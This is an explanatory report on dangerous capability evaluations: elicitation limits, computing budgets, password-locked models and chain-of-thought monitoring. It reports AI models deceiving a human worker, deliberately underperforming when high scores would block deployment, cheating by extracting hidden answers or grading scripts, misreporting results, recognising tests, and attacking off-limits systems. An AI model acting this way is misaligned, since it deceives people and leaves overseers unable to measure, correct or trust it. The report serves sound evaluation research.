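# Weaknesses of dangerous capability evaluations that their proponents concede, and the case for relying on them anyway

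## What dangerous capability evaluations are and what is decided by them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would make severe harm possible, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack or helping someone build a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their most advanced models, usually before release and sometimes during training, and a few outside organisations run them too. The companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and what protections to put around it. The people who build and run the tests have admitted almost from the beginning that the tests miss things, but they still rely on them.

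Developers need such tests because they don't program a general-purpose model's abilities into it one at a time. The model picks them up in training, and its developers find out afterwards what it has learned. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) warned that models could acquire skills in deception, hacking or weapons design this way without any developer seeking them. The 21 people who wrote it include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies whose policies matter most here. The paper defines "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a somewhat lower threshold for casualties, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, and the same threshold for economic losses.

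### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Shevlane and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from its propensity, meaning whether it would use a harmful ability. Testers examine propensity in alignment evaluations, for instance by checking whether a model resists attempts to shut it down. Developers also test their safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to prevent malicious use of a model.

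If a model is good at hacking, a capability evaluation tests whether it can break into a well-defended network when a skilled person does everything possible to make it succeed. In an alignment evaluation, testers look for signs that it would break in without being asked. A safeguard test checks whether the filters still block requests to break in after someone has spent a week trying to get around them.

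OpenAI writes separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards. For the capability tests, its staff use a "helpful-only" model, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Beth Barnes explained the reason in a 2023 interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*. She led ARC Evals, the team that tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release and later became the independent evaluator METR. Barnes said that when a model fails to do something harmful, it may be unable to do it or it may be refusing. She took little comfort from refusals because they did not seem robust.

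### Question sets, agent tasks and uplift trials

In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), Barnes describes how METR designs a test. The testers start from a threat model, a story of how something very bad could happen. They work out what an AI model would have to do in that story and turn those activities into tasks that they can run safely and repeat. If they can, they then distil the tasks into something shorter and cheaper. Each step away from the original story loses some realism, and the main forms of evaluation differ in how much they lose.

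Question sets are the least realistic evaluations, but a developer can run them quickly on every new model. OpenAI's biology evaluations, written by domain experts, test whether a model can supply sensitive information for each of five stages in making a biological weapon, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release. Some of the questions concern how to troubleshoot laboratory work. A model that can answer questions about a laboratory procedure may still be unable to guide someone through it. Barnes observed that exams that predict fairly well how good a human doctor will be are a much worse guide to what a model can do.

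In an agent task, testers connect the model to tools such as a command line or a web browser and have it pursue a goal over many steps. To test whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and earn the money to keep running, ARC Evals gave it parts of that problem, such as using a credit card to set up a server running a copy of itself. In one episode, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots, and turned to a worker on TaskRabbit. When the worker wondered whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment. For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), the same team tested four agents on twelve tasks. Because testers cannot let a model commit actual crimes, they often use proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous activity.

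In an uplift trial, the organisers give two groups of people the same risky or analogous task, let only one group use the AI model, and compare how well they do. This comes closest to measuring how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, which is the basis of OpenAI's definition of dangerous biological capability. It is also slow and expensive. Anthropic (2026), in the post that introduced version 3.0 of its safety policy, says it supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory and calls the results ambiguous.

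### From a test result to a decision

Evaluation scores matter because companies have said in advance how they will respond to them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 rested on what it calls conditional, or if-then, commitments. If a model reaches a specified level of ability, called a capability threshold, stronger safeguards must be in place. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy included a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on such frameworks.

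OpenAI's thresholds show how concrete the "if" can be. The table paraphrases the 2025 wording.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human help |
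| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity across many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

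If a model is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, and the 2025 text calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards for that level.

No score triggers any of this by itself. Staff first run automated tests and compare the results with scores, set in advance, that would suggest a threshold is near. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for slower work such as expert probing or laboratory studies. The group considers all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation. The company also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that, among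 other conditions, it says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

Models do sometimes reach these thresholds. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability in its forthcoming model Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra the first of its models to reach that level, which requires stronger safeguards. Between the two announcements, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, now that its models were approaching the thresholds.

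A threshold can serve this purpose only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) sets out three conditions. There must be reason to think that this level of ability makes the harm more likely; experts must be able to agree from the results whether the model exceeds it; and evaluators must define it while designing the test, so that the definition is not disputed after the scores are in. Anthropic has admitted trouble with the second condition, because some of its models clearly came close to a threshold and the company could not say with confidence whether they had passed it.

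### The inability argument

Before a model reaches a threshold, the case for releasing it is usually an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, even without safeguards. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the stronger safeguards were in place.

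The argument has three premises: causing the harm requires a certain ability, the tests would have brought out that ability if the model had it, and the tests did not bring it out. It follows that the model cannot cause the harm, whoever is using it and whatever it might be inclined to do.

Dangerous capability evaluations are attractive because they don't require anyone to trust the model's intentions or the strength of a filter. Shevlane and colleagues recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend). A model that really lacks those abilities passes even under that assumption. This reasoning also assumes that the tests would have found the abilities if the model had them, and almost all the difficulty lies there.

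### Elicitation and the lower bound

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, and Barnes said it made up most of her team's work on GPT-4. The testers gave the model a task, watched where it failed, and asked whether it might have succeeded with slightly different tools. Then they supplied those tools and tried again. They had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the internet, so a person acted as its browser and clicked where it told them to. Sometimes they had the model propose several next steps and picked the best one by hand, or corrected facts it had made up, to see whether there was a deeper failure of reasoning. Some of this substituted for fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour), which the team could not do at the time.

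A dangerous capability evaluation can show that a model has an ability more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. The most that anyone could get out of a model (*C*) is at least as great as what a particular group of testers did get out of it (*M*), because the testers' methods are among those someone could use. The difference between *C* and *M* is called the elicitation gap. If the model completes a task, the test sets a lower bound on *C*. If the model fails, the testers learn that *M* falls short of the task, but they learn very little about *C*. Setting an upper bound on *C* would require some assurance that no better method exists.

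Even a success can mislead if, as Barnes pointed out, the model got lucky or had seen something very similar before. A success on a proxy task shows only that the model can do the proxy task. *C* can also rise after release without any change to the model, because people keep finding better ways to use it. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. OpenAI accordingly regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

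### Concessions and charges

In this report, proponents are those who build, run or fund these evaluations or base policy on them. They include company safety teams, outside evaluators such as METR, and officials who write rules around test results. A concession is a proponent's own admission that the tests fall short. A critic may point out the same shortcoming but draw a different conclusion from it.

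Proponents of dangerous capability evaluations concede that the tests don't give a good upper bound on what a model can do. "We don't have good evidence of upper bounds," Barnes told Filan while describing how METR was trying to improve its measurements. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the same point as a criticism, arguing that no test based on observed behaviour can supply an upper bound and that relying on such tests becomes more dangerous as models improve. In reply, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts the lack of an upper bound and recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. The two sides therefore largely agree about what a test can show, but disagree about whether margins and other measures can make up for what it can't.

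Concessions deserve weight because the people making them know the tests firsthand and usually benefit when others trust the tests. One exception is Anthropic's admission about ambiguous thresholds, which came in a post explaining why it was replacing its earlier commitments with ones it thought it could meet alone. Anthropic cited the weakness of the tests as part of its justification for the change.

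Proponents have acknowledged weaknesses in dangerous capability evaluations since the field's founding documents. Shevlane and colleagues listed six limitations in their 2023 paper. Some risks depend on the world around a model, including other models that it might one day use as tools. Nobody can foresee every route to disaster. Some properties are hard to uncover, either because no one has yet found the right prompt or because a model that understands its situation behaves well on purpose during testing. Some abilities appear only at larger scale, which makes predictions from smaller models unreliable. Outside auditing was underdeveloped, and people might trust the results too much. The same year, Barnes called it "too much of a wishful answer" to hope for evaluations that perfectly captured whether a release was dangerous, and warned that a model's capabilities might look very different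 a year later even if its developer did nothing.

Proponents have since admitted to six main weaknesses:

- Tests can draw out less than a model can do, and Anthropic (2026), in its running log of policy changes, acknowledges that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques.
- A model may recognise a test or deliberately underperform on it, which OpenAI tracks under the name sandbagging.
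- A negative result, in which testers do not find the dangerous ability, is weak evidence that the ability is absent.
- The best models outgrow the tests, and Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly.
- Results can come too late, as when more powerful models were available by the time Anthropic's laboratory studies finished.
- Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access to the model, and OpenAI promises third-party testing only where it judges that a release warrants it and when it is "available and feasible".

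## Tests that draw out less than a model can do

In January 2025, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 77 tasks that tested how well they could work on their own, and compared the results with human performance. With METR's standard agent software, o1 performed slightly below what people achieved in one hour. When the testers tailored the software to o1, it roughly matched what people achieved in two hours.

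A gap of that size can change a decision. In an example testing protocol from March 2024, METR suggested a very conservative rule that a model scoring below one hour on its scale of task length was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. That scale is not the same as a comparison with people who have an hour, so the rule does not carry over exactly, but a change of software could clearly move a model across such a threshold. METR had already met the problem with o1-preview, an earlier version of o1. It found that o1-preview did not exceed the best public model it had tested, but added that it could not confidently put an upper bound on o1-preview's capabilities.

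These models are now far behind the best ones. Newer measurements have found larger gaps and traced them to particular choices testers make. Many of these measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

### Prompts and agent software

The simplest way for a test to miss an ability is to use a poor prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt that asks the model to translate French words as a professional translator would is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the prompt then supplies the ability. Prompts can also affect performance in ways testers would not think to check. For example, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that some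 models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Agent software, also called a scaffold or harness, runs a model in a loop, passes its commands to a computer, returns the results and controls what the model can remember. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the same model's pass rate on a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% when only the harness changed.

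In a fairly modest effort for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and structure of an agent built on a leading model. The agent's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as many tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write) to match the older agent's 25% success rate. On a public software-engineering benchmark, the best outside agents' lead over a minimal agent was widest in late 2024 and has since shrunk. AISI could not tell whether good agent software now matters less or the benchmark had become too easy.

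Good software can also make a model look more capable than it is. Riegler and colleagues built a pipeline that combined a very small model of 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) with hand-written pattern detectors and a library of attacks. The pipeline found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without these additions, the same model found no flaws that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, and two if they counted flaws for which it cited the right line of code. An attacker can build a pipeline too, so the combined score is the relevant one for judging the danger, but it is a poor guide to how much of that danger comes from releasing the model.

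### Attempts and computing budget

A model that fails a task once may succeed on the next try. METR's 2024 protocol warned that results could vary a great deal between runs of the same agent on the same task, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. A tester who runs the task once will probably see a failure, but an attacker who runs it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), which may be all the attacker needs.

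In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 submit repeated answers to tasks from five benchmarks, and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. Compared with counting only the first answer, this raised scores on every benchmark, by about 6 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields.

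On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 when they didn't. Hackers often get that kind of feedback automatically, because they can see whether an exploit works. The scoring is lenient in one respect, since it counts a right answer even if the model later abandons it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

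Testers also limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, mainly to save money. McFadyen and colleagues raised those limits and compared the models' results with their results at typical limits.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
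| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are averages over results that varied widely. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because testers already use generous limits there, which left less capability to uncover. The gain on HealthBench was small because the models stopped improving early, even though the usual limit is tiny.

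Among dangerous abilities, hacking shows the effect of the budget most clearly. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests in which the institute and the security firm Irregular gave models much larger budgets than testers normally allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five percentage points per doubling.

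A single run at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. That would hardly deter a criminal group with one target. Evaluators pay more because they have to run many tasks several times each to get a reliable success rate.

Tight token budgets first hide a model's ability to do the hardest tasks. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 follow-up from AISI, reports that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in step with the time a skilled human would take. Under a tight limit, an agent can therefore make a full attempt at shorter tasks but runs out of tokens on the longest ones. No model finished AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

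A larger token budget can greatly lengthen a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate. At the 80% success rate AISI uses, the best models' horizon on its shorter cyber tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the past year's trend across the best models about 60% steeper. Even the 14-hour figure may be too low, because McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on these tasks were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

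AISI cautioned that its March results came only from cyber tasks, with too few runs to measure success rates precisely, and noted that METR's results pointed to weaker gains on some software tasks. It expects extra computing to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

### Further training and hidden abilities

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting has not. To find out when it works, researchers need a model with a known ability that ordinary testing would miss. They know of few natural examples, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own. They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, using the model's performance with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

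Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters, and their tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, training on a single high-quality example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one carries less information. Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

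Recovery was much worse when the examples were poor. Locked models trained on examples from a weaker model surpassed that model but often stayed well below their own hidden level, however many examples the researchers supplied. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that Anthropic had used a similar method in 2024, when it fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude and then tested its weapons-related and cyber abilities. They wrote that their result weakened the conclusions that could be drawn from such tests.

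Testers who have no good examples but can recognise a good answer can use reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. The same difficulty would arise with a dangerous ability beyond what human experts can demonstrate, if the model seldom shows any sign of it.

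Greenblatt and colleagues say that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to bring out than those they locked on purpose. Their main experiments hid abilities by fine-tuning, which makes a fairly shallow change to a model. When they trained small models from the start with the lock in place, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. They also did not test gains from tools or agent software, so successful fine-tuning would not close that part of the elicitation gap.

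Later work has tried to build locks that are harder to break. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that recovering a hidden ability easily mostly shows that the lock was weak. A test model should resist the usual methods but still have the ability, since otherwise researchers may be trying to recover something that training has destroyed. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a stronger lock. After password-locking a model, the researchers trained its internal workings, as well as its answers, to differ when the password was missing. They could not use the password in their recovery method, because a tester who had it would have no need to recover anything. Instead they wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, which brought back part of the ability and gave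 them a signal to work from.

### What users could draw out and what deployment could unlock

If a developer had to measure *C*, the most that anyone could ever get out of a model, the task would be hopeless, because better methods keep appearing and cheaper computing lets more people afford budgets that only well-funded testers once had.

In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, written for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Josh Clymer argues that developers can aim for a narrower claim. He treats an evaluation as an upper bound on what will happen in a particular deployment, not on *C*, the most the model can do. Let *A* be the most that the people a developer worries about could draw out of the model. If the testers' own result, *M*, is at least as high as *A* and still below the dangerous level, then *A* is below that level too, whatever *C* is.

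In what Clymer calls human-bounding elicitation, testers stand in for malicious users and must be at least as good at getting results from the model. He gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists, probably be more skilled, and have access to the same published research. The argument assumes that the conditions of use stay fixed, so the developer has to repeat the tests as methods improve. It also assumes that the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond if the danger grows. Once the model's files are public, the testers would have to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which Clymer thinks is probably impossible.

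His comparison of labour and skill leaves out money. AISI's budget experiments show that a less skilled user can partly compensate by spending more on computing, so a large team working under a tight token limit may still get less out of a model than the people it represents could. A hostile government could also have more staff than any evaluator, and the example of lone terrorists does not apply to governments.

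Even without a clever user, a model may do worse in a test than in real use because something it meets in deployment brings out behaviour that the test did not. Clymer calls the attempt to rule this out generalization-bounding elicitation. A developer might use a helpful-only model and list the reasons a model might underperform, such as an aversion to harmful tasks, a habit of imitating how a human would do the task, or deliberate underperformance. It then argues that helpful-only training removes the causes that also show up during that training. An aversion to harm, for example, would show up if the training included a few dangerous tasks. The developer needs separate evidence against any cause that might appear only in the test itself.

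Fine-tuning on the dangerous task relies on different assumptions. Whatever makes the model underperform in the test must also make it underperform on the training examples, and training must then penalise and remove it. Clymer shows how the first assumption could fail when there are only ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If a test task has no close equivalent in the training set, the model might underperform on that task alone. Training can also fail to penalise underperformance when the model's best strategy is unlike anything a human would demonstrate. In one set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did. A model trained to copy the people could end up doing worse, much as Greenblatt and colleagues found with weak examples.

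### How evaluators respond

Helpful-only models deal with refusals, but they don't fix a tight token limit, poor agent software or too few attempts. By Clymer's argument, they may also leave rarer causes of underperformance in place.

METR's 2024 protocol set a standard for such tests. Testers should improve the prompts, software and fine-tuning on practice tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks. They should stop improving the agent only when another team could not "rapidly and predictably" do better, and they should read the records of failed runs to rule out bugs. The budget for running the model should be at least twice the cost of human labour on the task. By that rule, AISI's 50-million-token runs, which cost $10 on average, would be too short for a task that takes an expert several hours. METR also wanted evaluators to adjust the final score for possible later improvements.

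The standard can't protect against a method nobody has foreseen, because no other team could predictably have found it. Evaluators also can't always meet the standard. AISI admitted in 2025 that it might be underestimating what models can do, especially in the hands of attackers, because it often had no access to fine-tuning, did not use the largest possible computing budgets and did not always build special agent software. It has since begun testing the best models at several budgets, with very large ones for the hardest tasks, and is working on ways to estimate high-budget results from lower-budget runs.

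AISI also recommends publishing performance as a curve against computing budget instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, readers can see that the last point is only a lower bound. But a developer who wants to release the model still needs some reason to think the true figure is not much higher.

A lower bound is useful only if readers know how the testers got it, and in academic research they often don't. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, mostly for uses such as medicine, law and education. They compared the models in these papers with the best available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score and puts GPT-5 at 150. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about a third more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and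 Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was growing by about four points a year.

The size of that gap is uncertain because the audit had to estimate the testing dates of most papers. Among the 746 that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The evidence on reporting is stronger. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of testing. Of the full-text papers that tested reasoning models, which can work through a problem step by step before answering, only 21.2% said whether that feature was on. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they cannot say how many of those conclusions a newer model or better elicitation would overturn.

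## Models that recognise or cheat on the test

Testers control the prompts, budgets and further training, but not the model's own behaviour, which can make a score unreliable even when they have done their work well. A model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), deliberately do worse than it could (sandbagging), or get the marks without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key (cheating).

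Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, lowers a model's measured capability, so a dangerous model can look safe. Unnoticed cheating raises it, which undermines even the modest claim that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, because that claim holds only if the model really did the task. Testers who notice the cheating usually mark the run as a failure, which can make the score too low, since the model might also have managed the task honestly. Knowing that it is being tested does not by itself change a model's score, but models have acted on that knowledge in ways that made them look better and in ways that made them look worse.

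### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks at a 50% success rate. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model run on the same agent software.

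The result depended on how METR counted those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. The lowest assumes that Sol could not have done the tasks on which it cheated, which nobody knows. The highest counts the cheating as success, and lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the runs in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about a model this capable, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR also believes that the prompts in its agent software and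 the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so another team might have started from a different set of runs.

Seven months earlier, the same problem had made little difference to METR's conclusion. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff who read them confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Counting them as successes and also removing seven faulty tasks raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still regarded as far from concerning. With Sol, by contrast, the highest estimate was about 24 times the lowest.

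METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it. The trend is also a poor way to detect a model that has jumped well ahead of it, which is the case that matters most.

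Other developers' models cheat too, at very different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's test of how often models take shortcuts. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating probability, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek models were at 75% and Grok at 78%. If models differ this much on ordinary capability tests, marking every cheat as a failure will understate some models' capabilities much more than others'. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" could sometimes limit cheating.

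### What developers and evaluators admit about awareness

METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and found signs of evaluation awareness. OpenAI later quoted METR's observation that the model sometimes inferred correctly that it was in an evaluation but attributed the evaluation to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. By November, METR expected models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise its tasks relatively easily.

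In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a joint study of how test awareness grew in OpenAI's o3 during part of its reinforcement learning. This training was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. On alignment evaluations, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training included no alignment tests, so the model had not learned to spot them by practising on them.

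That figure is weaker evidence about dangerous capability evaluations than it may seem. When OpenAI returned to the same training run in March 2026, it reported that this kind of awareness had stayed at zero on capability tests. But metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored instead of just doing it, rose on both kinds of test. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo said the model regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it. Hobbhahn (2025) concluded in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that evaluations "just provide much lower signal now".

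OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) also tested whether a model's awareness of being tested affected how often it took covert actions, in which it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Removing the passages about testing from a model's reasoning made covert actions more common, and inserting such passages made them rarer. Training against covert actions cut their rate in o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but it also made the model more aware of being in a test, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

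These experiments measured propensity. On a capability test, a model that knows it is being tested might still try as hard as it can unless it has a reason to do badly. OpenAI gave o3 such a reason in a question-and-answer test where the model learned that a high score would block its deployment. The released version of o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of its capability training. During capability training, o3's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly when high scores blocked deployment, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that low scores did.

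A real dangerous capability evaluation creates a similar incentive, since a high score can delay a release or bring restrictions. Testers don't normally tell the model this, but companies state it in their published policies, which may be in the model's training data.

By September 2026, test awareness was common enough to weaken the results in a release document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found mentions of evaluation in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo said that, given this awareness and the short testing period of three days, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI also simulated its employees' coding work, using real past tasks to make the setting more natural, but Astra still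 showed awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI wrote that a test in which a model reasons about its grading can be treated much like one the model saw in training.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In AISI's tests for the same system card, Astra attacked simulated outside software projects that were off limits. It often considered that it might be in a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much this had influenced its behaviour. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the tests would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network.

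A larger comparison found an error in the same direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar cases from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. The test checked whether a model respected a warning that blocked its way. The models mentioned evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

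Whether models respected the warning depended on what they guessed the test measured. Models that guessed correctly respected it 61.3% of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions did so 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the warning for such an instruction. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample. If the result holds, testers can't correct for awareness by assuming that a model always behaves better when it suspects a test.

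Test awareness may also hide cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment designed to tempt it. The rate was 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice also found that the model had misreported the numbers its solution used in some runs that had looked honest. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

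Evaluators can try to make their tests more convincing, which Hobbhahn says has become a separate stage of Apollo's work. Realism alone isn't enough, because models also hold false beliefs. When an Apollo test told a model from OpenAI's o4-mini series about its successor, the model would not accept that anything called o4 or o5 existed, and Apollo had to rebuild the scenario around what it would believe. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Capability tests are also harder to disguise, because a task with a clear goal and a scoring rule already looks like a test.

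### Reading the model's reasoning

The main reply is that testers can look at how a model reached its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act or answer. Testers can have another model read this text for signs of cheating or deliberate failure, then check the flagged passages themselves. If a model must reason through a deception to carry it out, that reasoning should appear in the text.

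METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR had separate evidence that the method could work. It gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for a monitor to tell that the model had used it.

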